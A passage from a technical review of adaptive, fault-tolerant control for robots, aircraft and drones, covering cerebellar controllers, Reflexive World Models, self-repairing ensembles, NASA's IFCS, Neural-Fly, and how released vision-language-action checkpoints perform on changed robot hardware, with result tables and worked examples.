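The rule should also keep the robot from recovering fully from permanent faults. Once the correction brings the reward back to within δ of its best value, the gain starts to fall, and the reward should fall with it, so the reward would stay near the threshold. To avoid this, Jayasinghe and colleagues wait for the correction to settle, copy it into a fixed linear adapter, and switch off the learning. On the half-cheetah, the adapter generally matched or exceeded the online controller under permanent faults.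 But each fault and severity needed its own adapter, because fitting one adapter to several was unstable.

### Results by robot and severity

The main comparison covers three robots, each under three faults: weaker motors, more joint damping, and more ground friction. The table gives average returns over 30 runs. The fault estimator is paired with a policy trained to use its output. The simple online correction learns from the same tracking error, but without the random features or the reward-based gain.

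| Robot and fault | Uncorrected policy | Policy trained with faults | Fault estimator | Simple online correction | Cerebellar controller | Gain over uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, motors | 3,612 | 3,093 | 7,548 | 4,000 | 7,239 | 100% |
| Half-cheetah, damping | 5,093 | 3,491 | 8,810 | 5,517 | 7,502 | 47% |
| Half-cheetah, friction | 11,958 | 12,315 | 11,738 | 11,672 | 19,517 | 63% |
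| Ant, motors | 4,542 | 5,278 | 3,128 | 4,273 | 5,622 | 24% |
| Ant, damping | 3,816 | 4,001 | 3,376 | 4,712 | 4,728 | 24% |
| Ant, friction | 3,796 | 3,528 | 2,207 | 2,984 | 4,551 | 20% |
| Humanoid, motors | 8,168 | 11,620 | 5,754 | 8,703 | 13,981 | 71% |
| Humanoid, damping | 10,108 | 12,597 | 7,790 | 9,687 | 15,282 | 51% |
| Humanoid, friction | 11,099 | 14,694 | 9,265 | 12,839 | 19,825 | 79% |

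Jayasinghe and colleagues summarise the gains under moderate faults as 66% on the half-cheetah and 53% on the Humanoid. The half-cheetah figure matches the three half-cheetah results combined, but the three Humanoid results in the table combine to about 67%, which is higher than the summary figure.

The gains are large on the half-cheetah and the Humanoid but smaller and less certain on the Ant, especially with added friction, where individual runs varied by far more than the difference between the averages. An older cerebellar design scored higher than the new controller on the Ant with added friction (4,985), and a correction trained in advance scored higher on the damped Ant (4,918). The fault estimator beat the new controller on two half-cheetah faults, after training on the same kinds of fault, but did worse than the uncorrected policy on the other two robots. The comparison leaves out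 the healthy robots' returns, so readers can't tell from the percentages how much of the lost performance came back.

Severity mattered more on robots that have to balance. The controller helped the half-cheetah at every severity tested. On the Ant, it did worse than the uncorrected policy at some of the highest levels of damping and friction. It also did worse on the Humanoid under some severe faults. Jayasinghe and colleagues attribute the Humanoid results to failures of balance and coordination that joint-by-joint corrections can't repair. They had limited the Humanoid's motor and damping faults to its hips, knees and ankles, because faults in every joint made it collapse almost immediately with or without the correction.

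These faults are also fairly mild compared with most broken hardware. On the half-cheetah, motor strength ranged from 40% to 90% and was the same in every joint. None of the tests involved a single limp or locked joint.

### A bounded correction can still cause a fall

Jayasinghe and colleagues say their controller has a "do-no-harm" property. They prove that the correction can't exceed the product of the largest permitted gain, weights and features, but state that they offer no formal guarantee of stability.

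A simple example shows why the two differ. Suppose a healthy robot's tilt θ, in radians, follows

θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1c

from one step to the next. A constant correction of 0.15 makes it lean by 0.15 radians, or about 9 degrees, which it may survive. If a fault weakens the robot's balance so that θ′ = 0.99θ + 0.1c, the same correction leads to a lean of 1.5 radians, and the robot falls. The correction stayed within its limit both times.

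The evidence for a healthy robot is better, but narrow. With the controller switched on and no fault, the half-cheetah's return changed by less than 0.5%, but the half-cheetah is an easy case because its episodes don't end when it falls over. The researchers report no equivalent figure for the Humanoid, where an unnecessary correction could do more damage. The healthy-robot analysis also used an extra gate, which they call diagnostic, that compared the reward with a recorded healthy average. It isn't clear that the controller behind the main results had the same protection.

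Many methods that adapt online seem to make healthy robots perform worse. *RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such methods on frozen policies for a simulated arm. All seven lowered success on an unchanged robot by more than five percentage points, the paper's limit for doing no harm. The tests didn't include the cerebellar controller.

Sagar and Senanayake (2026), in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, get a firmer guarantee by using the motors' temperature, current and voltage. When those readings are normal, their system passes the policy's command on unchanged, by design. On a real arm lifting an object, success rose from 75% to 85% with a hot shoulder motor and from 70% to 85% with a hot shoulder and wrist. Each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the gains are two and three extra successes. The same rule means that a stripped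 gear, which might leave all three readings normal, would then receive no correction. The guarantee also covers only the command, and they too make no claim about stability.

### Steering towards a world model's prediction

A recorded stride is a limited target, since it contains only the situations the healthy robot met during that run. Stein Brito and McNamee generate a new target at every step in a method called Reflexive World Models. From the current latent state z, a frozen world model F predicts where the policy's command a₀ would take a healthy robot:

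ẑ′ = F(z, a₀).

A small network produces a correction c to the policy's action a₀. The robot executes a₀ + c and reaches the actual next state z′. The network then learns to reduce ‖ẑ′ − z′‖², where ẑ′ is the next state predicted by the world model. The policy, encoder and world model stay frozen, and the method needs no reward.

Suppose a command of 1 used to move a joint by 0.1 radians, and the motor now has half its strength. The model still predicts 0.1, but the joint moves 0.05. Making the prediction match the movement would require lowering the command fed into the model. The method reverses the sign of the gradient that would lower it, and so raises the real command instead. The error disappears when c reaches 1, because the command is then 2, which moves the weakened joint by the original 0.1 radians.

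The policy has to leave room for such increases. Stein Brito and McNamee penalized commands above 0.5 during training, while the limit was 2, so their policy could usually double its commands. A policy that already sends full commands leaves no room, so the method isn't ready for every existing policy.

Reflexive World Models earned an average reward of 361 on a simulated Walker whose motor gains drifted continuously, compared with 312 for TD-MPC2 with full retraining and 233 for the uncorrected policy. A million steps took 1.8 hours, compared with 16.5 for TD-MPC2. A second comparison used agents that had already trained on the same motor faults, which changed each motor's gain by up to 50% either way. While the faults were active, the median normalised reward was 0.60 for Reflexive World Models, 0.36 for TD-MPC2 and 0.12 for a fixed policy. With normal motors, however, the pretrained TD-MPC2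 did better.

A correction can also continue after the fault is gone. In a simpler test with a moving point, removing the disturbance made the point veer the other way until the controller readjusted. A robot might do the same just after a repair.

Stein Brito and McNamee also present a theorem that the tracking error shrinks by a factor γ at each step, where

γ = 1 − ηα² + ηL².

Here α is the weakest response of the predicted state to a command, and L is an upper limit on that response. Since α can't be larger than L, γ is at least 1. The formula as printed therefore doesn't show that the error shrinks, so the evidence for the method is its simulations.

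### An old model as a description and as a target

A planner needs the model relearned because its prediction of 0.1 radians is wrong for the damaged robot. But that prediction is still the correct target for the policy, which needed the joint to move that far. A model relearned to predict the actual 0.05 radians would leave no error to correct, so the robot would keep moving too little.

The cerebellar controller uses its recorded stride as a target in the same way. After a stumble, though, the recorded posture is still that of a normal stride, which may be far from the robot's current state, while the world model's target is one healthy step from that state.

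RoboAda puts an old model to a related use, measuring how the robot's response has changed. An inverse model, trained on the healthy robot, estimates the command that would have produced a given motion. If the policy commands 0.8 and the inverse model returns 0.4 for the motion that followed, the robot is responding at half strength. The program compares three explanations for each direction of motion: nothing has changed, the response has been scaled or shifted by a constant amount, or the change depends on the robot's state. It then picks the commands that should best reproduce the policy's plan. Including "nothing has changed" as an explanation protects a healthy robot from unnecessary corrections. Across five frozen policies and eleven simulated changes, such as hidden loads and weak joints, average success rose from 27.8% to 62.9%.

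Even a target-based method relies on the old model to describe which way the robot moves when a command changes. Reflexive World Models uses the healthy robot's response to decide which way to change a command. If a wiring fault reversed a motor, a command meant to move the joint 0.1 radians would move it −0.1 radians. The method would then raise the command, driving the joint further the wrong way. ReDRAW handled reversed commands on the Duckiebot because it corrected the model's predictions instead of trying to make the robot match them.

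### Targets that the damaged body cannot reach

No command can make a locked knee follow a healthy stride. In the cerebellar controller, the knee's tracking error therefore persists, and the correction for that joint grows until it reaches its limit. This doesn't help the healthy joints, because each joint's weights learn only from that joint's own error. The healthy joints may even hinder a limp, since their reference is still the normal stride.

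Reflexive World Models could in principle do better, because its error covers the robot's whole state. On the simulated Humanoid, disturbing individual motors led to adjustments in several joints. But its theory assumes that commands can still influence every part of the predicted state, which isn't true when a joint locks. Stein Brito and McNamee tested only changes in motor strength and left changes in body shape to future work.

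It may be better to set the target at a higher level. A seven-joint arm has one more joint than it needs to place and orient its hand, so it can often still produce the planned hand motion with one joint locked. *CAPABLE* (Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues, 2026) tested whether preserving that motion is enough, using a simulated arm controlled by a frozen vision-language-action model. With one particular joint locked, the uncorrected policy succeeded in 24.8% of trials. A classical method that redistributed the planned hand motion among the working joints reached only 32.9%.

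The paper's own method reached 59.3%. It adds a correction of at most 0.1 in each of the six directions of hand motion and rotation. The correction is trained on task success instead of agreement with the original plan, so the method can choose a different motion when the planned one no longer works. It still needs a description of the damaged body, which comes from an encoder that estimates how much each joint can still respond to commands. Success on the healthy arm hardly changed, at 90.8% compared with 91.4%.

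The robot had trained with other joints locked, but never the one locked in that test. On a real Franka arm with joints locked in software, the method succeeded in 24 of 30 trials, compared with 13 for a similar correction that encoded all the joints together. In simulation, that simpler version outperformed the method when a joint had reduced range or partial strength. Learning to work around locked joints may therefore be poor preparation for a joint that still moves a little.

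### Ensembles that repair themselves

Controllers that follow a target need accurate readings, because a sensor offset would make them move the real joint to the wrong angle, as it would with the knee's motor controller.

*Self-Repairing Recurrent Ensembles for Real-Time Recovery from Distribution Shift* (Lemmel, Wendel Garcia et al., 2026) handles sensor faults by training several networks to do the same job from different random subsets of the sensor readings. If one sensor fails, the networks that never used it are unaffected. Unlike the other policies in this section, these networks keep learning after deployment.

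Each network outputs a command μ and a variance σ², which is larger when it is less certain. The program combines them one at a time. With a running result μ̄ and variance σ̄², the next network changes the result by

k(μ − μ̄), where k = σ̄² / (σ̄² + σ²).

Suppose one network outputs 0.8 with variance 0.01, and a second, affected by the bad sensor, outputs −0.4 with variance 0.09. Then k is 0.1 and the combined command is 0.68, close to the first network's output. The program then trains every network towards the combined command, using a loss that gives more weight to the uncertain ones. It repeats this after every step, without an expert or a reward.

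A simulated Ant robot stopped walking when one of its readings, the angle between its torso and front left leg, was shifted. Ensembles whose networks each used about 50% or 70% of the readings recovered nearly all of their original performance within 100 episodes with learning switched on, but none recovered with it off. When a different leg sensor was stuck at zero, an ensemble using half the readings recovered only partly.

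The method depends on at least some of the networks outputting the correct command. If all of them output 0.8 when the correct command is 0.2, training has no disagreement to correct. It might even make the networks more confident, because a network that already outputs the combined command can reduce its loss by lowering its variance. In the closest test, every network in the ensemble used all the readings, including the shifted one, and the ensemble failed to recover even with learning on.

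Several simultaneous sensor faults could have the same effect. A network that uses a random half of the readings has a one in two chance of avoiding one bad sensor, but only a one in 32 chance of avoiding five. With ten such networks, there is about a 27% chance that at least one avoids all five, and that network would still have to outweigh the other nine. Lemmel and colleagues have not tested simultaneous faults in mixed sensors or run tests on a physical robot.

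A weak motor is harder still to handle because it makes every network wrong in the same way. All the networks learned from recordings of a healthy robot, so when a knee loses half its strength, they tend to output similar commands, each half as effective as it should be. Hiding some of the readings doesn't help, because none of the networks was trained on a weak knee. Comparing the robot's motion with a world model's prediction would reveal the error, so combining an ensemble with a world model might cover both kinds of fault, if the program could tell them apart.

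## Aircraft and drones with pretrained aerodynamic models

Flight-control engineers often want a proof that an adaptive controller is stable, and limiting the size of its corrections can't provide one. Researchers at NASA and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) have flown aircraft whose controllers had such proofs and used aerodynamic models, some of them neural networks trained in advance. Adaptation worked well when the wind or the aircraft's natural stability changed, but when a control surface or motor stopped responding, the early versions helped little and sometimes made the aircraft harder to control. The proofs did not rule this out because they guarantee only that errors stay within some limit, which can be large.

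### A network trained on the wrong nozzles

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System flew on a heavily modified F-15B with no mechanical link between the pilot's stick and the control surfaces. The project's aim was to keep an aircraft controllable after a surface jammed or the airframe suffered damage. Williams, in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, describes the first generation, which had four main parts:

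1. A pretrained network supplied aerodynamic derivatives. These are numbers such as the change in nose-up moment per degree of angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. According to NASA, the network learned them from wind-tunnel data and stayed fixed in flight.
2. A controller used the derivatives to keep recalculating its gains.
3. An identification program estimated the actual derivatives from the aircraft's motion.
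4. A second network learned the differences between the estimated and pretrained values, so that it could recall them in similar flight conditions.

Engineers pretrained the network on data for square engine nozzles, but the aircraft had round ones. They discovered the mistake only after the 1999 flights, in which the aircraft handled poorly in pitch. When the project resumed in 2001, they deliberately kept the faulty network to see whether the other parts could detect the error.

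In the summer of 2003, the identification program found at least part of it. During an automated 15-second manoeuvre, it corrected the angle-of-attack derivative by more than 50%, and a second run gave almost the same correction (0.0024 instead of 0.0025). The two estimates for vertical force agreed less well, at 0.0017 and 0.0030. The aircraft recorded these corrections but did not use them in flight. In a simulator, they improved the predicted pitch handling from Level 2 to Level 1, the best category.

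The program could not estimate every derivative, because pilots tend to move several control surfaces together. If two surfaces always move by the same amount, only their combined effect can be estimated from the aircraft's motion. The engineers therefore cut the number of estimated derivatives from 26 to 13, which left any errors in the others uncorrected. The automated manoeuvre avoided this problem by moving the surfaces at different frequencies, but a pilot may not want to try that in a damaged aircraft.

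### A frozen tail surface

The second generation, which flew in 2006, did not try to identify the aircraft's derivatives. As Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, explain, it started from a simplified, fixed model,

ẋ = Ax + Bu,

where x describes the aircraft's motion and u the positions of its control surfaces. To produce a desired acceleration ẋ_c, the controller computes u = B⁻¹(ẋ_c − Ax). A small network for each axis adds a correction, which is a weighted sum of its inputs b. The weights W change in flight by

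ΔW = −G(Z·b + L|Z|W)·Δt,

where Z measures the error, G sets the learning speed, and the term with L pulls the weights back towards zero.

NASA simulated two kinds of failure. One altered how the canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, responded to the angle of attack. This made the aircraft less stable and changed A. The other changed B by freezing the left stabilator, one of two movable tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. A pitch command then produced half the usual pitching moment and also caused a strong roll.

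Burken, Hanson and colleagues report in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws* that adaptation generally improved pitch control considerably after the canard failure. The stabilator results were mixed. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. Both gave the healthy aircraft a 2 for precise tracking.

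| Left stabilator frozen | Pilot | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At its normal position | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| At its normal position | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2° away | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2° away | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4° away | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4° away | B | 3 | 4 in both |

Adaptation had less to correct than the engineers expected, because the pilots adapted too. During the tracking task, they unconsciously pushed the stick diagonally when they mainly needed to correct pitch. With the surface frozen 2° away, pilot A found that the adapted aircraft responded faster in pitch, and the unwanted roll fell by about 30%. Pilot B, however, experienced pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft and keep it rocking.

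Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to a weight that fed roll commands into the pitch axis. A second weight, in the roll network, could have offset it by changing from −0.15 to −0.5, but it hardly moved. The network had a dead zone, a threshold below which it ignores errors, and this discarded nearly everything it could have learned from after the failure. Engineers had set the dead zones at 120% of the errors seen in simulated flights of a healthy aircraft, to stop the network from reacting to trivial errors.

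Burken and colleagues found another cause. One of the network's inputs came from the same error that drove its learning, so that input's weight tended to grow in one direction. A delay of 50 to 60 milliseconds between the network and the flight computer made this worse. They removed the input, used smaller dead zones in the roll axis, and slowed learning during abrupt manoeuvres.

With the stabilator frozen at its normal position, the average tracking rating was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the original second-generation network and 3 with the revised one. When pilots banked the aircraft from side to side, the largest error in roll rate was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, much the same with the original network, and 7 with the revised one. The ratings were few, and pilots never repeat a manoeuvre exactly, but the error measurements also suggest that the revised network performed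 better.

The original version already had a Lyapunov proof that the errors and weights stay bounded. Such a proof defines an energy-like quantity that grows with the errors, then shows that it must shrink whenever it exceeds some level. The bound on the errors did not protect against pilot B's oscillation, because the roll errors during it were so small that they fell inside the dead zone.

### Neural-Fly: a learned basis with adjustable coefficients

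Caltech's Neural-Fly used a larger pretrained model but changed less of it in flight. O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, wrote the force that a drone's ordinary equations leave out as

f ≈ φ(x)·a.

Here φ is a neural network that takes the drone's velocity, tilt and motor commands as inputs, and a is a list of 12 coefficients. The network's outputs form a basis, a set of patterns mixed in proportions set by the coefficients. The idea is that all winds share the same patterns, so only the coefficients have to change for a new wind.

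Training used 12 minutes of flight data, two from each of six steady winds. For each wind, the program fitted *a* by least squares on one batch of data, then improved φ on another batch. Because a drone leans further into a stronger wind, φ could learn to identify the wind instead of learning patterns shared across winds. To discourage this, a second network learned to predict the wind from the output of φ, and training penalised φ when the predictions were correct.

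In flight, φ stays frozen. The controller subtracts its estimate φâ from the force it commands, and updates the coefficients by

dâ/dt = −λâ − PφᵀR⁻¹(φâ − y) + Pφᵀs.

The first term pulls the coefficients gently towards zero. The second corrects the difference between the predicted force and the measured force y. The third responds to the tracking error s, which combines the velocity error with Λ times the position error. R reflects the measurement noise, and P sets the speed of learning. P itself follows

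dP/dt = −2λP + Q − PφᵀR⁻¹φP,

so it grows when the coefficients are uncertain and shrinks when the data pin them down.

For example, if a single coefficient has φ = 2 and â = 1, the predicted force is 2 newtons. With P = 0.1, R = 1 and a measured force of 3 newtons, the second term raises â by 0.2 per second, towards the correct value of 1.5.

O'Connell and colleagues flew a 2.6 kg quadrotor along a figure of eight in a wind tunnel. The table gives its mean distance from the intended path in centimetres. Training covered winds only up to 6.1 metres per second, so the last two columns show results in stronger winds than those used in training.

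| Controller | No wind | 4.2 m/s | 8.5 m/s | 12.1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard nonlinear controller | 10.8 | 9.9 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Same adaptation without a learned basis | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.9 | 11.2 |
| Neural-Fly, basis from another drone | 3.4 | 4.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 8.7 |

The basis in the third row came from a drone with a different shape and about half the weight, yet it worked almost as well as the test drone's own basis. This is encouraging for pretrained models in general, but both drones were intact quadrotors, so the test does not cover a broken one.

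### What the stability theorem promises

The theorem behind Neural-Fly states that the position error shrinks exponentially until it is no larger than the greatest value, over time, of

C₁‖d‖ + C₂‖ε‖ + C₃(λ‖a‖ + ‖ȧ‖),

where ε is measurement noise, ȧ is how fast the right coefficients change, and d = f − φa is the part of the force that the basis can't express. C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants.

In a simple case with feedback gain K, a constant unexplained force d leaves a position error of d/(KΛ). With K = 10 and Λ = 2, a force of 1 newton pushes the drone 5 cm off its path, and 10 newtons push it 50 cm off. The theorem covers both cases, but the drone would fit through the gates in the Caltech tests only in the first, because they left about 10 cm of clearance.

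O'Connell and colleagues show that their theorem keeps the errors bounded even if the pretrained network φ outputs only zeros. The evidence that the network is useful therefore comes from the flights.

### Why losing a rotor is different from wind

A hypothetical flat craft has one rotor at each end of a bar, each 0.2 metres from the centre. It needs 10 newtons of lift to hover, 5 from each rotor. Its pretrained basis represents only the effect of vertical wind, so its single pattern, written as (lift, roll torque), is (1, 0).

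A downdraught that removes 2 newtons of lift has the effect (−2, 0), which the basis matches exactly with a = −2. If the right rotor fails, the craft loses 5 newtons of lift and the left rotor exerts an unopposed torque of 1 newton-metre, so the effect is (−5, 1). The torque in a·(1, 0) is zero for every value of a, so this effect lies outside the span of the basis, the set of effects it can produce.

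The best available fit, a = −5, makes the torque imbalance worse. The controller responds to the missing lift by commanding more thrust from both rotors. Only the left one responds, so the missing lift grows with the command until each rotor's command reaches 10 newtons. The lift is then correct, but the torque has doubled. Adding a torque pattern to the basis would let the model represent this torque, but the controller still couldn't correct it because the craft has no spare rotor to restore the balance.

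The real Neural-Fly has a similar gap. Its φ models three components of force but no torque, and a standard controller handles the drone's tilt.

There is a second difficulty, which O'Connell, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Learning-based Minimally-Sensed Fault-Tolerant Adaptive Flight Control*, describe. Because φ takes motor commands as inputs, the predicted force depends on the command, which in turn depends on the predicted force. The controller deals with this loop by using the previous command each time. For one motor with a fraction η of its strength and an accurate model of the loss, this gives

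new command = desired force + (1 − η) × previous command.

At half strength, the command settles at twice the desired force, which is correct. With a dead motor, it rises by the desired force at every step and never settles. To prevent this, the theory requires

σ·L < 1,

where L is the most the learned force can change per unit of command, and σ is the largest factor by which converting force back into commands can magnify it. Training keeps φ from changing too steeply for this reason. An accurate model of a dead motor would break the condition, so a network that satisfies it can't describe the failure properly.

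### Identifying the failed motor

The 2023 successor, Neural-Fly for Fault Tolerance, therefore handles motor failures separately. It estimates the unexplained force as

B₀(Ĥ − I)u + φ(x,u)â.

B₀ converts the motor commands u into forces and torques on the healthy aircraft. The diagonal matrix Ĥ contains each motor's estimated strength η̂, from 0 to 1. The first term is the thrust the motors have lost, and the second is the familiar aerodynamic model.

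The program finds η̂ by minimising the squared prediction error, weighted towards recent data, plus a penalty γ·Σ|η̂ᵢ − 1|. This penalty is the same for one dead motor as for eight motors that have each lost an eighth of their strength. A squared penalty would be eight times smaller for the eight weakened motors, which would bias the estimate towards spreading a fault across many motors. After estimating η̂, the program treats very weak motors as dead and nearly healthy ones as fully healthy.

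Finally, it recalculates how to share the work among the remaining motors. It keeps sending the failed motor its usual commands, because a dead motor and a healthy one behave the same when neither receives a command, and the estimate could not distinguish them.

The researchers tested this on a 9.4 kg drone with eight motors. They trained φ on ten minutes of healthy flight, then switched off a motor while the drone flew at 7.5 metres per second. With an outer motor off, Neural-Fly alone increased the mean position error by 74% compared with the standard controller, while the version that identified the fault reduced it by 48%. The table shows the average peak errors in the drone's orientation over four such failures.

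| Controller | Roll | Pitch | Yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.4° | 8.1° | 12.9° |
| Neural-Fly alone | 9.9° | 9.5° | 15.7° |
| With fault identification | 7.5° | 7.4° | 7.0° |
| With a sensor reporting the failed motor | 3.6° | 3.4° | 1.9° |

Neural-Fly did little harm when an inner motor failed, but error increased greatly when an outer motor was off. That increase fits the two-rotor example, because an outer motor exerts more torque for the same lift.

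The pretrained basis was still useful after the failure, even though it was trained only on healthy flight. Without it, the program estimated motor strength reasonably well in a hover, but its estimates became inaccurate once the drone began to manoeuvre. Suppose a moving drone is missing 8 newtons of lift, 3 from the airflow and 5 from a dead motor. If φâ accounts for the 3, the program can attribute the remaining 5 to the dead motor. Without φ, it has to attribute all 8 to motor faults and may identify a healthy motor as faulty too.

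In the last row of the table, where the fault is inferred from motion, the estimates took 0.66 seconds to settle and the orientation errors peaked at two to four times those of the controller with a sensor. Motor-speed sensors are clearly better where they are available. Caltech's *Virtual Sensors Help Aerial Vehicles Stay Aloft When Rotors Fail* reports that the group has also tested a similar method on ground vehicles.

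### What the proofs assume, and which faults break them

Neural-Fly's proof assumes that the drone receives the force the controller commands, apart from the unexplained force f. The lost thrust of a dead motor can be counted as part of f, but the unexplained remainder d then grows with the commands. The theorem bounds the error only if d is bounded, and nobody can state a bound on d before knowing how large the commands will be. Wind doesn't cause this circularity, because it doesn't get stronger when the motors speed up.

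The successor's proof removes this problem by including the motors' strength, but it adds the assumption that this strength changes at a limited rate. An instantaneous failure would violate that assumption, although a real motor takes a moment to spin down, so the rate is high but finite. The proof also assumes that the working motors can produce every combination of lift, roll, pitch and yaw the controller commands. O'Connell and colleagues concede that the precise conditions for keeping the recalculated commands bounded are difficult to write out.

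A drone with eight motors can still meet the second assumption after losing one, but a quadrotor can't, because its three remaining rotors can't independently control four quantities. Engineers have long known how to keep a quadrotor in the air after such a failure by letting it spin freely about one axis, but that gives up control of yaw, which this proof requires.

Motor limits can also invalidate a stability guarantee, because the proof may require a command of 1.3 from a motor that can deliver at most 1. The successor's method of dividing the work among motors takes these limits into account, but its stability proof doesn't show that the commands will always stay within them.

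### Learned controllers for rotor failure since 2025

Some newer controllers learn the whole response to a fault by reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a Transformer to infer a code for the drone's current condition, much like the adaptation modules of walking robots. In simulations with weakened rotors, the controller succeeded in 95% of trials with a position error of 0.129 metres, compared with 86% and 0.153 metres for existing adaptation methods. A weakened rotor is easier to handle than a dead one because it still responds to commands.

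*Fault Tolerant Control of a Quadcopter using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) leaves flight tests, the loss of two rotors, and comparisons with conventional controllers to future work. Those comparisons matter because conventional methods already perform well. In *Nonlinear MPC with Motor Failure Identification and Recovery* (2020), a real six-rotor drone with no learned model identified a switched-off motor within 0.18 seconds and kept control of its yaw.

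## Released vision-language-action models on changed hardware

Neural-Fly's engineers could measure the drone they trained for, but many laboratories download a policy that someone else trained on another robot. A vision-language-action model (VLA) such as π0.5 turns camera images and a written instruction, like "put the bowl on the plate", into movements of a robot arm. Developers release its trained parameters as a file called a checkpoint, but a laboratory that downloads one rarely has the same arm, gripper, cameras and camera positions. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes an extreme case. OpenVLA, a widely used model, had learned from single arms that used one external camera and received 3 to 10 commands a second. The new robot had two arms and three cameras and received 25 commands a second, so the researchers retrained the model.

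Hwang, Seo and Won (2026), in *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints*, tested released models on different robots without retraining. In simulation, every model they tried failed with a new gripper, while a new arm usually did little harm. A short calibration corrected most errors in how the robot carried out commands. But a check based on camera images missed failures with a physical cause, which is a serious weakness for detecting hardware faults.

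### Reproducing the published results

Hwang and colleagues ran public checkpoints of OpenVLA, π0.5, X-VLA, GR00T N1.7 and τ₀-VLA on tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a Franka Panda arm moves household objects. They first checked that they could reproduce each model's published score, and found that this depended on settings that are easy to miss.

On one set of tasks, OpenVLA succeeded in 68% of episodes when the program reset its random seed before each episode. It scored 78% with the developers' seeding, and 88% with both their seeding and their version of the simulator. The published figure is 84.7%, and the OpenVLA paper mentions neither the seeding nor the simulator version. π0.5 scored 97.75% with the documented command but 91.25% with the settings stored in its checkpoint, which make the robot carry out 50 commands instead of 10 before the model processes a new image.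 A laboratory that didn't check these settings could easily blame its hardware for a difference caused by software, which for OpenVLA was as large as 20 percentage points.

### Changing one part at a time

The researchers then changed one part of the robot at a time and kept the scene fixed. The table shows the number of successes out of 120 episodes, three for each of 40 tasks.

| Robot | X-VLA | π0.5 | OpenVLA | GR00T | τ₀-VLA |
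|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 116 | 108 | 96 | 113 | 116 |
| Different arm (UR5e) | 106 | 88 | 37 | 99 | 98 |
| OnRobot 2FG7 gripper | 3 | 11 | 3 | 14 | 15 |
| DH PGC-50-35 gripper | 5 | 8 | 1 | 30 | 12 |
| Robotiq Hand-E gripper | 0 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 4 |
| Base turned by 15° | 114 | 25 | 18 | 55 | 74 |
| Controller gain halved | 117 | 23 | 82 | 104 | 115 |

A script could lift the bowl with each of the three grippers, so the models were failing at a grasp the hardware could perform. OpenVLA was the only model that did badly with a different arm. It is also the only one without a wrist camera, but it differs from the others in many other ways, so the missing camera may not be the reason.

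Sensitivity to camera rotation also varied. Rotating the external camera by 10° cut X-VLA's successes from 116 to 10, while rotating the wrist camera by the same angle cut them only to 113. With the same wrist camera rotation, π0.5 had 63 successes.

Turning the base matters because most of these models output relative commands, such as "move 10 cm forward". If the base has turned by 15° and the program doesn't correct for it, that command leaves the hand 2.6 cm from where it should be. X-VLA outputs a target position instead. *LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also found that rotating the command frame barely affected X-VLA, and suggests that a fixed target lets the robot keep correcting the remaining error. If each correction is off by 15°, an initial error of 10 cm shrinks to 2.6 cm after one correction and 0.7 cm after two.

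### Calibrating the response to commands

For the models with relative commands, Hwang and colleagues developed a correction called response matching, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged:

1. From one starting position, the robot makes six short test movements, forwards and backwards along each of three axes.
2. A least-squares fit finds the matrix M that best converts the commands into the measured movements.
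3. The same test on the training robot gives its matrix, M₀.
4. During a task, the program multiplies each movement command by C = M⁻¹M₀.

A command a then moves the new robot by MCa = M₀a, as it would have moved the training robot. If the gain has halved, M is 0.5M₀ and C doubles every command. If the base has turned by 15°, C turns every command back by 15°. The angle measured from the test movements was 14.5°.

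The table shows how π0.5 performed, again out of 120 episodes. By default it used chunks of 50 commands.

| Change | No correction | Chunks of 10 | Response matching | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 108 | 114 | 108 | 114 |
| Base turned by 15° | 25 | 83 | 110 | 116 |
| Base turned by 30° | 3 | 29 | 110 | 116 |
| Gain halved | 23 | 109 | 80 | 117 |

With the base turned by 15°, response matching also raised OpenVLA from 18 to 87, GR00T from 55 to 113 and τ₀-VLA from 74 to 114. Exactly undoing the known angle gave 97, 110 and 116 respectively, so only OpenVLA had much room left to improve.

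More frequent image processing corrected for the halved gain but not for the turned base. Presumably the hand still follows the right path when the response is weak, only more slowly, while a turned base pushes every movement sideways. Response matching was less effective on the halved gain, perhaps because the robot can't double a command that is already near its limit.

M₀ is a target, like the healthy stride in the cerebellar controller, but someone has to measure it on the training robot. That is trivial in simulation, but a laboratory with a downloaded checkpoint would need the developers to publish M₀. *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* (2026) describes another system that measures each new robot's response to commands, along with its camera geometry, instead of retraining.

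### Correcting for a new gripper

A new gripper changes both the wrist camera's image and the physics of grasping. To separate the two effects, Hwang and colleagues tested the original gripper with the appearance of the 2FG7, and the 2FG7 with the appearance of the original. With only the appearance changed, X-VLA succeeded in 0 of 100 episodes, π0.5 in 2, GR00T in 72 and τ₀-VLA in 49. With only the physics changed, X-VLA succeeded in 43, π0.5 in 35, GR00T in 29 and τ₀-VLA in 9. The unfamiliar image was therefore the larger problem for X-VLA and π0.5, while the changed physics was the larger problem for GR00T and τ₀-VLA.

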